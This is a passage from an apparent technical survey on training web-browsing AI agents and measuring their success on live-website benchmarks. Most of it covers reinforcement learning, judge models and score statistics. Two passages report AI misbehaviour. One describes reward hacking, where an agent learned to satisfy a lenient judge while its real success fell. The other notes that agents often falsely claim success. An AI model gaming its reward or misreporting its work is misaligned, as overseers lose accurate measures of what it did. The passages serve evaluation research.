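Rare successes and rare failures both have a strong effect. If all five attempts have the same result, the model learns nothing from them. Yang and colleagues discard such groups, which removes most tasks on sites that block the agent, as well as tasks that have become too easy.

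The quantity to maximise is then

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{|y_{i,t}|}\sum_{k}\min\big(\rho_{i,t,k}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t,k},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A_i\big).$$

$G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and $y_{i,t}$ is the thought and action at step $t$ of attempt $i$. For each token $k$, $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. Clipping limits how far one batch of attempts can change the model. If a token in a successful attempt had a probability of 0.10, the algorithm stops raising that probability once it reaches 0.128. If the attempt failed, the algorithm stops lowering it at 0.08.

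All the steps of an attempt share the same advantage. If the agent clicks the wrong branch, goes back and then finds the right hours, the update makes the wrong click more likely along with the other steps. Over many attempts this should mostly cancel out, because wrong clicks appear more often in failures than in successes, but it is an inefficient way to learn which steps mattered.

### Rewarding a step or a finished task

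Rewarding single steps is one way to get a more precise signal. The model receives a recorded page and proposes an action, and a rule checks whether the action matches the recording. This needs no browser or judge. AutoWebWorld's trajectories suit this method because they come with the exact element and coordinates for every step. Yang and colleagues list GUI-Libra, an earlier agent from several of the same researchers, as an example of stepwise GRPO with rule-based rewards.

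Step matching, like the Multimodal-Mind2Web benchmark, gives no credit for a valid action that differs from the recorded one. In the library example, the recorded agent scrolls down the list of branches. A student that typed "Eastgate" into a search box instead would get no reward, even if searching were quicker. The recorded pages also come from the teacher's route, so the student still gets no practice with the consequences of its own mistakes.

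Rewarding the student for finishing the task lets it take any route that works and learn from its own mistakes, but each attempt requires a real or synthetic website and a check on the result. Some RL methods divide the credit among the steps by training a second model, called a critic, to estimate the chance of success at each point. If a click lowers that chance from 60% to 20%, the algorithm can discourage the click even if the agent later recovers. GRPO doesn't train a critic, which saves computation but makes the credit given to each step less precise.

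### WebGym: imitating its own successes

In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) rewarded finished tasks with a simpler method than GRPO. They gathered tasks from ten existing collections, including InSTA, and had GPT-4o list the facts that a correct attempt at each task must establish. They measured a task's difficulty by its number of facts and removed some facts to create easier versions. For example, a request to find a concert by a prizewinning pianist has nine facts in three groups, and leaving out one or two groups gives five easier tasks. The resulting training set has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 live websites.

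The student, Qwen3-VL-8B, attempts these tasks, and GPT-4o checks the results. An attempt earns a reward only if it satisfies every fact on the list. The student then trains only on its successful attempts, with essentially the same loss as in SFT. Bai and colleagues note that this is the same as imitation learning on filtered data, except that the data comes from the student and changes as the student improves.

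They also discard any step that leaves the screenshot unchanged, even in successful attempts. Ordinary training had already reduced repeated actions, and this rule made learning faster. The rule resembles the step filters that developers use on teacher trajectories, but it needs no judge.

The test set has 1,167 tasks, each on a different website, and none of those sites appears in the training data. The model's success rate rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. The following table gives the best result for several versions of the training:

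| Training tasks | Success on unseen websites |
|---|---|
| Mostly harder tasks, with half of the subject areas removed | 31.0% |
| Mostly harder tasks, all subject areas | 34.5% |
| Easy tasks only | 36.9% |
| All difficulties in their natural proportions | 38.2% |
| The same, with fewer steps allowed | 42.9% |

Easy tasks were more useful than hard ones. Bai and colleagues attribute this to there being far more easy tasks, spread over many more sites, so the student rarely trains on the same one twice. The last row shows the effect of cutting the step limits for easy, medium and hard tasks from 15, 30 and 45 to 10, 20 and 30. They suggest that the tighter limits exclude trajectories that succeeded only after many unnecessary steps.

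These figures are the highest points on Bai and colleagues' test-set curves, so they are somewhat optimistic. Each has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so chance could explain the smaller differences between rows but not the overall gain of 16.7 points. GPT-4o's checks guided the training, and GPT-4o apparently also scored the test, so part of the gain may come from the agent learning what GPT-4o accepts. The results are still good evidence of transfer to new live sites, because the training and test data came from different websites, not just different tasks.

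### OpenWebRL: GRPO on live websites

Yang and colleagues also train on live websites, but with far fewer tasks and with GRPO:

1. They take WebGym's tasks and remove those that overlap with the benchmarks, those on obscure or unstable sites and near-duplicates. About 2,200 remain for RL.
2. They fine-tune Qwen3-VL-4B on 412 successful trajectories from Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, keeping the shortest success for each task.
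3. The student attempts the RL tasks in groups of five, for 90 rounds with a limit of 15 steps and then for 50 rounds with a limit of 30.

An attempt gets a reward of 1 if GPT-4.1 judges it successful and 0 if not. The reward is −1 if the attempt ends because the model repeatedly wrote actions that the harness couldn't parse. In a group with four ordinary failures and one attempt that ended this way, the four failures have above-average rewards, so the update makes them slightly more likely.

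Live sites cause many failures unrelated to the model. The harness retries pages that don't load, runs every attempt in its own isolated browser, and can exclude attempts from training when the browser or the judge fails. Up to 100 browsers run at once. The main stage of RL took about 300 B200 GPU-hours, a tenth of the time Fara-1.5's SFT took, but the model trained with RL was less than half the size.

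| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B before training | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| After SFT | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| After SFT and RL | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
| Teacher (Qwen3-VL-235B) | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% |

RL added more than SFT on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web and about the same on DeepShop, and the student outscored its teacher on all three. Only the lead on WebVoyager is clearly larger than chance, but even matching the teacher would be impressive for a model with about a sixtieth of the parameters. Imitation alone would be unlikely to produce a student better than its teacher, since it trains the student to reproduce what the teacher does.

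Yang and colleagues removed tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks but don't report removing the benchmarks' websites. The 412 trajectories come from a part of WebGym that concentrates on popular sites, so some of the gain is probably transfer to new tasks on familiar sites. WebGym's smaller gain is better evidence about gains on unfamiliar sites.

The SFT stage was necessary, since starting RL from the untrained model raised success on the hard Online-Mind2Web tasks by only 2.3 points, compared with 22.3 points when RL followed SFT. But when Yang and colleagues used 1,900 trajectories for SFT instead of 412, the model stopped improving sooner and ended up worse. They suspect that heavy imitation makes a model less able to change, but the larger set was also less carefully selected, which may be the real reason.

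Their tests of what the model needs to remember suggest a possible reason for repeated actions. After every action, the harness compares the page before and after and gives the model a short text report of the result, for example that a click caused no visible navigation. The model also keeps all its earlier thoughts, but only the latest screenshot. With attempts limited to 15 steps during training, the model completed 65.0% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. Without the text reports it completed 57.0%, and without its earlier thoughts only 41.3%. Adding a second screenshot made almost no difference (65.3%). An agent with no record of what it has tried is likely to try it again, so BrowserForge's loops may be partly due to what the model receives as input rather than to its training.

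Yang and colleagues also tried WebGym's approach of imitating successful attempts, starting from the same fine-tuned model. With imitation, the success rate on live tasks fell steadily to below 30%, while GRPO raised it above 50%. (These figures come from a different test setup than the table above.) They conclude that imitating filtered attempts isn't enough. But the same approach worked for Bai and colleagues, who had over a hundred times as many tasks. They also found that performance dropped when the student was given the same hard tasks repeatedly. Yang and colleagues' imitation version also lacked the rule that discards groups with identical results. Imitation probably works when the supply of fresh tasks is large, and GRPO probably makes better use of a small one.

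The judge matters more in RL than in filtering. In filtering, a lenient judge adds bad examples to a fixed dataset, but in RL the student can learn to repeat whatever the judge wrongly accepts, a problem known as reward hacking. When Yang and colleagues used an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, rewards rose during training while success on the benchmark fell. They then trained a judge of the same size to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts on 12,500 attempts. The agent trained with this judge averaged 68.3% over the three benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for the agent trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and training it avoided the $545 per run that GPT-4.1's verdicts cost.

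After RL, many of the remaining failures were outside the model's control. Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts and attributed 51 to blocked access or other problems with the site or browser. Another 27 came from poor reasoning or losing track of the user's conditions, and 13 from misreading the page or clicking in the wrong place. They attributed the other 9 to faulty tasks or wrong verdicts from the judge.

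## Measuring success on live websites

Yang and colleagues traced about half of the failures they examined to blocked access and other problems with the site or browser. A better model would probably have failed those tasks too, so a low score on live websites isn't always the agent's fault. A high score can be just as misleading, because the people who run a test decide which tasks to include, how long the agent may work and who judges the result. Two teams tested the same model on the same benchmark and got scores 40 points apart.

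### How a live test works

A test on a benchmark such as WebVoyager or Online-Mind2Web usually goes like this:

1. The researchers check the tasks and update any dates that have passed.
2. For each task, the harness opens a fresh browser, usually on the site's home page, and gives the agent the instruction.
3. The agent works until it finishes, reaches the step limit or gets stuck at a page that it can't pass.
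4. The harness may repeat attempts that failed because of the site or the connection.
5. A person or a judge model decides whether the agent completed the task.
6. The researchers divide the completed tasks by the total, sometimes after removing tasks that no agent could have done.

The protocol for Fara-1.5 is unusually detailed. Awadallah and colleagues refresh time-sensitive tasks, run their models three times on each benchmark and report the average. If a site blocks the browser, they rerun the task in a second pass. They score each benchmark with the judge its developers published.

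Fara-1.5 stops to ask for permission or missing details, but a benchmark has no user to reply. The harness therefore gives the same reply every time, telling the agent to continue without making up information or taking a step that needs approval. This is sensible, but a harness that ended the attempt at the first question would give the same model a lower score.

### Tasks that need only a search engine

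Xue and colleagues suspected that many WebVoyager tasks were too easy, so they built a very simple agent to check. It writes a Google query, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there. It never clicks, types or scrolls on the website itself. The agent completed 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks spread over the benchmark's 15 sites. With only 100 tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 61%, but Kar and colleagues and others now cite the 51% as evidence of a weakness in the benchmark.

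An agent that can't use a date picker or a filter can still get full credit on tasks it can answer through Google, though a user who wants a fact may not care how the agent found it. If an agent scores 75% on WebVoyager, up to two thirds of its successes could be on tasks that don't require operating a website.

The same simple agent completed 22 of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks, including about half of the easy ones, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. The easy tasks therefore have much the same problem as WebVoyager, and scores on the medium and hard tasks are better evidence that an agent can navigate.

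The harness also determines whether an agent can take this shortcut. The original WebVoyager agent and Fara-1.5 both have an action that opens a search engine. In their own tests, Xue and colleagues started each agent on the relevant site and told it not to use Google.

### Outdated and blocked tasks

*WebHarbor* reports that 22% of WebVoyager's 643 tasks, or about 141, are outdated. An agent can't book a flight for a past date, so these tasks lower every agent's score unless someone updates them. Updating them also changes the benchmark slightly. Xue and colleagues replace expired Online-Mind2Web tasks with new ones of similar difficulty, so scores from different years come from partly different tasks. To compare two models fairly, researchers should run them at about the same time.

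Blocking has a larger effect. In the *WebHarbor* team's experiments, sites blocked about 38% of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks. Tang and colleagues found blocks in only 9 of the 100 attempts they examined on the same benchmark. They counted an attempt as blocked only if the agent mentioned the block in its reasoning, so they may have missed some, but the true rate probably also differs between teams and dates.

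Suppose a benchmark has 300 tasks, sites block 60 of them, and the agent completes 120 of the other 240. The score depends on what the researchers do with the 60:

| Treatment of blocked tasks | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 120 / 300 | 40% |
| Run them again (half now open, and the agent completes half of those) | 135 / 300 | 45% |
| Leave them out | 120 / 240 | 50% |

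Tang and colleagues count blocked tasks as failures, Awadallah and colleagues rerun them, and *WebHarbor* excludes them. Wu and colleagues test on only the nine most stable of WebVoyager's 15 websites. Counting blocked tasks as failures comes closest to what a user of that setup would experience, while excluding them is a better measure of the agent's skill.

Excluding invalid attempts may leave an unrepresentative set of tasks. *WebHarbor* compared three agents on Online-Mind2Web, but only 139 of the 300 tasks were valid for all three, and 128 of those were searches for information. It reports a score of 70.4% for its own model with invalid attempts excluded. If sites also blocked 38% of the tasks in that run, counting those as failures would lower the score to about 44%.

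### Step limits and retries

The original WebVoyager tests allowed 15 steps per task, while some later teams allow 100. When Kar and colleagues raised the limit from 15 steps to 30 on Online-Mind2Web, their 8-billion-parameter model, Weblica-8B, went from completing 32.6% of tasks to 39.2%. The untrained version of the model barely improved, reaching 28.6% with 30 steps. The apparent benefit of training was therefore about 4 percentage points with 15 steps and more than 10 with 30. Kar and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning taught the model to make use of longer attempts.

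A low limit also penalizes agents that work in small steps, such as one that moves a calendar forward a month at a time. But a high limit costs more, and users may not want to wait. OpenAI's Operator, one of the agents Xue and colleagues tested, took up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks and used 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed.

Retries are harder to compare. According to Kar and colleagues, the tests of Fara-7B allowed up to five retries per attempt, and those of MolmoWeb up to ten, when the failure seemed to come from the environment. They object that this discards failures selectively. Repeating an attempt after the browser crashes is reasonable, but if an agent wanders around a site until the connection times out, the failure is partly its own, and a retry gives it a second chance.

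### The WebVoyager judge

Most WebVoyager tasks have no fixed answer, so He and colleagues relied mainly on people to score them. To make testing cheaper, they also tried GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, as a judge. It receives the task, the agent's final answer and the last few screenshots, and decides whether the agent succeeded. They compared its verdicts with human ones on 300 tasks:

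| Screenshots the judge receives | Success rate according to the judge | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 47.7% | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Last two | 55.3% | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| Last three | 54.3% | 81.3% | 0.62 |
| All | 58.3% | 85.3% | 0.70 |

The agent's attempts are the same in every row, yet its score varies by more than ten points.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what would occur by chance:

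$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if people and the judge gave verdicts at random, each at their usual success rate. In the last row, people and the judge each accept nearly 60% of attempts, so they would agree about 51% of the time by chance. That gives (0.853 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.70. Three human annotators reached a similar value among themselves before discussing their verdicts, so the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

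The choice of judge model can also decide which agent comes first. He and colleagues ran their agent with three different models and had each of those models judge all the attempts:

| Judge | Agent run by GPT-4o | Agent run by GPT-4V | Agent run by Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1% | 63.0% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4V | 55.5% | 57.1% | 52.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 54.9% | 55.1% | 61.6% |

Each model's attempts ranked first when that model was the judge. Some of the gaps are small enough to be chance, but Claude 3 Opus moved from last place to first when it was the judge. A developer who trains a student on one model's trajectories should therefore use a different model as the judge.

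### Six agents checked by people

By early 2025, the developers of Operator and of Browser Use, an open-source agent, were reporting success rates of close to 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues tested both on Online-Mind2Web, along with four other agents. At least two people labelled every attempt, and a third settled any disagreement. The table also includes scores from three versions of WebJudge, their automatic judge:

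| Agent | People | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini | WebJudge-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% | 28.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% | 26.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% | 24.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% | 48.7% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% | 59.0% |

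Browser Use completed only 30% of the tasks, no more than SeeAct, the agent that Zheng and colleagues published in early 2024. Xue and colleagues conclude that earlier results were too optimistic. The new test combined harder tasks, human scoring and a ban on Google, so its results don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

They also write that several recent agents underperform SeeAct. The data don't support that, because the scores of the four weakest agents are within eight tasks of one another. The top two agents, Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7, lead by far too much for chance to explain, but longer attempts may have given them an advantage. The three open-source agents could take at most 25 steps, while Claude Computer Use 3.7 could take 50, and Operator's attempts often ran to more than 100 screenshots.

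Agents have improved a lot since then. The GPT-5.4 agent that produces Fara-1.5's training data completes 83% of the same benchmark.

### WebJudge

WebJudge has three stages:

1. A model lists the key points of the task, which are the requirements that the instruction states.
2. A model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. The judge keeps those rated 3 or higher.
3. A model reads the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

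Unlike the WebVoyager judge, Xue and colleagues' judge doesn't receive the agent's final answer. They left it out because agents often make false claims, and they found that these led the WebVoyager judge to pass many failed attempts. The disadvantage is that an agent could open the right page for a library, report the wrong closing time and still pass.

WebJudge's rules for filters are strict. If the user wants something for under $50 and the agent sets the filter to under $25, the attempt fails. It also fails if the agent types all the requirements into a search box instead of using the filters, even if the first result is what the user wanted. But an agent can pass if it does everything correctly and the site finds no matches, so some outdated tasks may count as successes.

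WebJudge, running on OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, agreed with human judgments of these six agents' attempts 85.7% of the time. The WebVoyager judge agreed 78.7% of the time when running on o4-mini and 73.9% when running on GPT-4o, well below the 85.3% that He and colleagues had found on their own benchmark. It agreed with people less often on longer attempts, probably because the important screenshots were hard to pick out among dozens of others.

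Agreement rates can make a judge look better than it is. People rejected 70% of Browser Use's attempts, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them 70% of the time. The WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o agreed with them on 71.3% of those attempts, and WebJudge with o4-mini on 89.3%.

A lenient judge also makes agents look more alike. If an agent's true success rate is $p$, and the judge accepts a share $\alpha$ of failures and rejects a share $\beta$ of successes, the reported score is

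$$q = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha.$$

In Rosset and colleagues' comparison, the WebVoyager judge marked 60% of failed attempts as successes and 12% of successful attempts as failures. At those rates, an agent that completes 30% of tasks would score 68%, and one that completes 60% would score 77%, so the 30-point difference between them would shrink to about 8 points. The error rates come from only 106 attempts, so they are imprecise, but a judge that accepts failures always raises the weaker agent's score more.

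Published tables sometimes mix scores from different judges. Tang and colleagues score their models with WebJudge-7B, but the scores they list for Operator (61.3%) and Browser Use (30.0%) match the human scores from Xue and colleagues' tests. WebJudge-7B gave Browser Use only 24.3%. *WebHarbor* scores Online-Mind2Web results with o4-mini and the judging method from AgentTrek. With GPT-4o, that method agreed with people only 66.9% of the time on the three agents where Xue and colleagues could test it. The o4-mini version may be better, but its scores aren't directly comparable with WebJudge's.

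### One model, two scores

UI-TARS-1.5-7B is a small open agent from ByteDance that many teams use as a baseline. It scored 26.5% on WebVoyager in Wu and colleagues' tests of AutoWebWorld, but *WebHarbor* lists it at 66.4%, a result from the Fara-7B tests.

The two tests differed in several ways. Wu and colleagues used nine sites, a limit of 15 steps and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Kar and colleagues report that the other test had a limit of 100 steps. The later Fara-1.5 protocol keeps most of the same settings, but updates old dates and uses GPT-4o with the WebVoyager judge's instructions.

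The step limit is the most obvious difference, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The original agent from He and colleagues also had 15 steps, and people judged that it completed an average of about 62% of tasks on the same nine sites. Those sites were slightly easier for it than the full set, so the choice of sites is unlikely to explain the low score either.

Outdated tasks may partly explain the low scores in Wu and colleagues' test. Nine of the twelve models completed nothing on Google Flights, where He and colleagues' agent had completed 59.5% of tasks two years earlier. The harness probably contributed too. Gemini 3 Pro completed only 5.5% of tasks in Wu and colleagues' test. Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model from the same family, completed 74.4% of WebVoyager tasks when Gupta and colleagues used it as a single-agent teacher with accessibility trees. GPT-5.1 scored 19.0% in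 Wu and colleagues' test and 55.9% in the *WebHarbor* team's results.

Comparing models within one test is much safer than comparing scores from different tests, but a harness can still suit one model's way of giving coordinates better than another's. Baseline scores also vary between papers. Before any web training, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 23.2% on Online-Mind2Web in Kar and colleagues' tests, 27.7% in Tang and colleagues' and 32.0% in Yang and colleagues'. The model has two versions, one of which reasons at greater length, and this explains part of the difference. But the range is nearly nine points, more than many training methods add, so researchers need to run the untrained model themselves under the same conditions as the trained one.

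### How much of a gain could be chance

A well-run test still has a limited number of tasks. If an agent's true success rate is $p$, its score on $n$ tasks has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a success rate of 30% on 300 tasks, this is 2.6 percentage points.

Tang and colleagues report that training on BrowserForge raised their smaller model from 25.7% to 33.3% on Online-Mind2Web, or from about 77 tasks to 100. To test whether this could be chance, one can pool the two results, which gives 177 successes in 600 attempts, or 29.5%. The difference divided by its standard error is then

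$$z = \frac{0.333 - 0.257}{\sqrt{0.295 \times 0.705 \times \left(\frac{1}{300} + \frac{1}{300}\right)}} \approx 2.1.$$

If the training had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 4% of the time. The training probably helped, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 14.9 points, so the true effect could be almost nothing or about twice the reported figure. The larger model improved from 88 tasks to 114 ($z$ = 2.2), which makes chance a less likely explanation for both results.

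Smaller differences on benchmarks of this size are weak evidence by themselves that one model is better than another. Wu and colleagues describe their 7-billion-parameter model as the best in their WebVoyager test, with a success rate of 27.4% compared with 26.5% for UI-TARS. Their results for individual sites work out to 97 and 94 successes out of 353 tasks, a difference of three.

In this kind of test, with 300 tasks and a success rate of around 30%, a method has to raise that rate by about 10 or 11 percentage points to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant gain. Many useful improvements are smaller than that.

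### Paired tests and repeated runs

The calculation above treats the two sets of results as if they came from different tasks. Because both models attempted the same 300, a paired test can do better. It uses only the tasks on which the models differ. Tang and colleagues' totals would fit these made-up results, for example:

| | Trained model succeeds | Trained model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model succeeds | 57 | 20 |
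| Untrained model fails | 43 | 180 |

The models get the same result on 237 tasks, which therefore don't help to show which is better. On the other 63, the trained model wins 43 and loses 20. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, gives

$$z = \frac{43 - 20}{\sqrt{43 + 20}} \approx 2.9,$$

which would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The gain is still 23 tasks, but the evidence for it is much stronger. If the two models' successes were unrelated, they would differ on about 125 tasks and $z$ would be back to 2.1.

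*WebHarbor* illustrates the advantage of a paired test. Its model completed 28.8% of 226 WebArena tasks and the comparison model completed 20.4%, or about 65 and 46 tasks. An unpaired test gives a probability of about 4% that such a difference would arise by chance. *WebHarbor* used a paired test and found a probability below 1%. A paired test requires each model's result on every task, and others can check it only if researchers publish those results.

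Running each task several times helps with another source of noise. The same agent can complete a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, because it samples different actions or the site changes. Let $p_i$ be the agent's chance of completing task $i$. With $r$ runs of $n$ tasks, the standard error of the average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V + \frac{L}{r}\right)}.$$

$V$ is the variance of $p_i$ across tasks, which reflects how much they differ in difficulty. $L$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which reflects luck within each task. Running each task more times reduces only the effect of luck.

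We can estimate both $L$ and $V$ from Kar and colleagues' results. On Online-Mind2Web, Weblica-8B completed 39.2% of tasks in a single attempt and 50.3% at least once in two attempts, so $L$ is about 0.11 and $V$ about 0.13. With 300 tasks, the standard error is 2.8 points for one run and 2.3 points for three, and more runs could not bring it below 2.1 points.

That remaining error comes from the choice of tasks. It matters when someone uses the score to predict how the agent will do on other websites, but less when they compare two models on the same benchmark, since a difficult task is usually difficult for both. Repeated runs and paired tests therefore work well together.

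### What several attempts show

Researchers often report pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in $k$ attempts. With the same notation, its expected value is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - (1-p_i)^k\big).$$

Gupta and colleagues report that MolmoWeb-8B completed 78.2% of WebVoyager tasks in one attempt and 94.7% at least once in four attempts. If the judge's verdicts are right, the model can do most of the tasks it fails on a given attempt. That doesn't mean a user would get the right result 94.7% of the time.

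Two agents with the same score on a single attempt can have very different results over four:

| Agent | One attempt | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 50% chance on every task | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| Always completes half the tasks and never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Pass@k favours the first agent, but many users would prefer the second because they could learn which tasks to give it.

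To benefit from four attempts, a user needs a way to pick the successful one. Gupta and colleagues have a judge model choose the best attempt. If the same judge also scores the benchmark, its choice will always look right, even when the attempt failed. Some tasks are also unsafe to repeat, since four attempts at placing an order could result in four orders.

A judge's false acceptances also accumulate over several attempts. If it accepts 8% of failures and its mistakes are independent, a task the agent can never do has a 28% chance of counting as a success after four attempts. If it accepts 60%, the chance is 97%. Real mistakes are probably not independent, because a page that misleads the judge once is likely to mislead it again. The true inflation should therefore be smaller, but pass@4 still needs a stricter judge than a single attempt does.

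Kar and colleagues use pass@k, which counts a task as complete if any of k attempts succeeds, to argue that Weblica-8B outperforms MolmoWeb-8B with less computation. With two attempts of 30 steps each, Weblica averages 47.6% over three live benchmarks, while MolmoWeb averages 42.4% with at least 100 steps. But MolmoWeb was retried only after failures blamed on the environment. With a single attempt, Weblica averages 35.6% and still leads on Online-Mind2Web, by 39.2% to 35.3%, but trails on the other two benchmarks.

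### A checklist for reading a reported score

- How many tasks and websites does the score cover, and did the researchers remove any?
- Did they update old dates, and did they test all the models at about the same time?
- Could the agent answer from a search engine without using the site?
- How many tasks did sites block, and do those count as failures?
- Did every agent have the same step limit and the same rules for retries?
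- Which judge decided on success, which model ran it, and how often does it accept failures?
- Did the researchers test the untrained model themselves, with the same harness and judge?
- Is the score for one attempt or for the best of several, and how many runs does it average?
- Is the gain larger than chance would explain? On 300 tasks, be wary of anything under about 7 points unless there is a paired test or repeated runs.
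- Do the training data include the test websites, or tasks modelled on the benchmark?

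## Evidence from trajectories recorded on real websites

The last question on that checklist, whether the training data include the test websites, is often the hardest to answer for trajectories recorded on real sites. Popular websites are convenient for both collecting data and testing agents, so the training and test sites tend to overlap. Training on such recordings raises success on live benchmarks. On sites absent from the training data, the clearest gain from a teacher's recordings is about eight percentage points. Larger gains usually come with test sites that appear in the training data, a better teacher, or a newer base model (the model before web training).

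### Early results

He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *OpenWebVoyager*, tested their agent separately on familiar and unfamiliar sites. They first trained Idefics2, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,165 trajectories that GPT-4o had recorded on 48 popular sites. In each of three further rounds, the model attempted 480 new tasks on the same sites, up to five times each, then trained on the original trajectories and the attempts that GPT-4o judged successful.

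| Test | Tasks | Completed before practice | Completed after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, sites in the training data | 643 | 128 (19.9%) | 166 (25.8%) |
| Mind2Web, sites in the training data | 112 | 7 (6.3%) | 22 (19.6%) |
| Mind2Web, new sites | 106 | 7 (6.6%) | 11 (10.4%) |

The model completed only four more tasks on new sites, which could easily be chance, and He and colleagues call the improvement there unstable. In another version of the third round, which added extra trajectories for the sites where the model did worst, it completed 19 tasks on new sites. Most of that improvement was in travel, where the test has just two websites.

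The model may not have become much better at using even familiar sites. It could restart from a search engine when it got stuck, and it did so more often after each round. On WebVoyager, successful attempts that included a restart rose from 8 to 40, while those without one rose only from 120 to 126. Some of the 40 might have succeeded without restarting, but most of the gain seems to come from learning when to leave the site.

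Pahuja and colleagues collected far more data for Explorer and report that small models trained on it outperformed earlier web agents, including larger ones, on live and saved pages. This is encouraging, but those agents differ in more than their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trajectories.

*InSTA* (2025) covers still more sites but used a weak teacher. Llama 3.1 70B attempted one task on each of 150,000 live sites, and a judge running on the same model assigned full confidence of success to 16.7% of the attempts, or about 25,000. When so few attempts succeed, even a strict judge accepts many failures. If this judge had the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured for the Universal Verifier, about 41% of the accepted trajectories would be failures. That would make them poor training data for a small model, despite the number of websites covered.

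### MolmoWeb with less data

Gupta and colleagues trained MolmoWeb on different shares of an earlier version of their dataset, which had about 134,000 trajectories in full. They tested each model with a limit of 30 steps:

| Benchmark | With 1% of the data | With 10% | With all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 44.5% | 63.2% | 68.5% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 11.7% | 20.4% | 21.9% |

The first tenfold increase in trajectories added 18.7 points on WebVoyager and 8.7 on Online-Mind2Web, and the second added 5.3 and 1.5. The 1.5-point gain on Online-Mind2Web amounts to four or five tasks, so the last 120,000 trajectories may not have helped there at all.

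Gupta and colleagues write that a tenth of the data gives 85 to 90% of the performance (the figures above give 92 to 93%), and they credit their mixture. That could explain why a small sample works well, but it doesn't explain why the other nine tenths of the data add so little.

A more likely reason is that most of the additional trajectories come from the same websites. The final dataset, excluding short excerpts from human recordings, has more than 160,000 trajectories on about 2,600 domains, or roughly 60 per domain. A random tenth of it would still include most of the sites, so the rest would mostly add new tasks on sites already covered.

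The 30-step limit may also make these tests understate the benefit, as a 15-step limit did in Kar and colleagues' tests. MolmoWeb's teacher improved from 34.8% to 44.8% on that benchmark when its limit rose from 30 steps to 100. A student that had learned to finish longer tasks would score only slightly higher for it under the 30-step limit.

The experiment has no result for the untrained model, so we can't tell how much of the 44.5% came from the first 1% of the data. Still, it is fairly clear that around 13,000 trajectories gave most of the benefit, so collecting ten times as many from the same sites would probably be a poor use of money for a developer on a small budget.

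### Human and synthetic recordings of the same tasks

In the same set of experiments, Gupta and colleagues compared human trajectories with synthetic ones. The last two rows of the table come from a separate test in which people and the text-only teacher worked from the same instructions:

| Training trajectories | Number | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 28,000 | 27.8% | 13.2% |
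| Synthetic | 106,000 | 67.8% | 22.0% |
| Both | 134,000 | 68.5% | 21.4% |
| Human, same tasks | 2,700 | 35.4% | 9.0% |
| Synthetic, same tasks | 2,700 | 53.0% | 16.8% |

Adding 28,000 human trajectories to the synthetic ones made no clear difference. Gupta and colleagues suggest several reasons. There were fewer human trajectories, and their tasks were less like those in the benchmarks. People also used some actions the teacher didn't, such as dragging, and scrolled by varying amounts, while the teacher always scrolled one screen. Finally, a model wrote the thoughts for the human trajectories afterwards, in a different style.

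Quantity and choice of task cannot be the whole explanation, because synthetic data still led when the tasks were matched. It led by 17.6 points on WebVoyager, by 24.4% to 19.8% on DeepShop, and by about 50 tasks to 27 on Online-Mind2Web, a gap that is unlikely to be chance.

Gupta and colleagues offer two explanations for this result. People explore, especially on sites they don't know, so their recordings contain detours. The teacher takes more direct routes with the help of the accessibility tree. Trajectory lengths in the final dataset support this, with human trajectories averaging 20.8 steps and the main teacher's averaging 11.4, although the tasks differ and small scrolls add to the human count.

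If long routes are the problem, the 30-step limit exaggerates it, because a student model that copies 20-step demonstrations has only 10 steps left to recover from mistakes. Running the same models with a 100-step limit would show how much of the gap remains.

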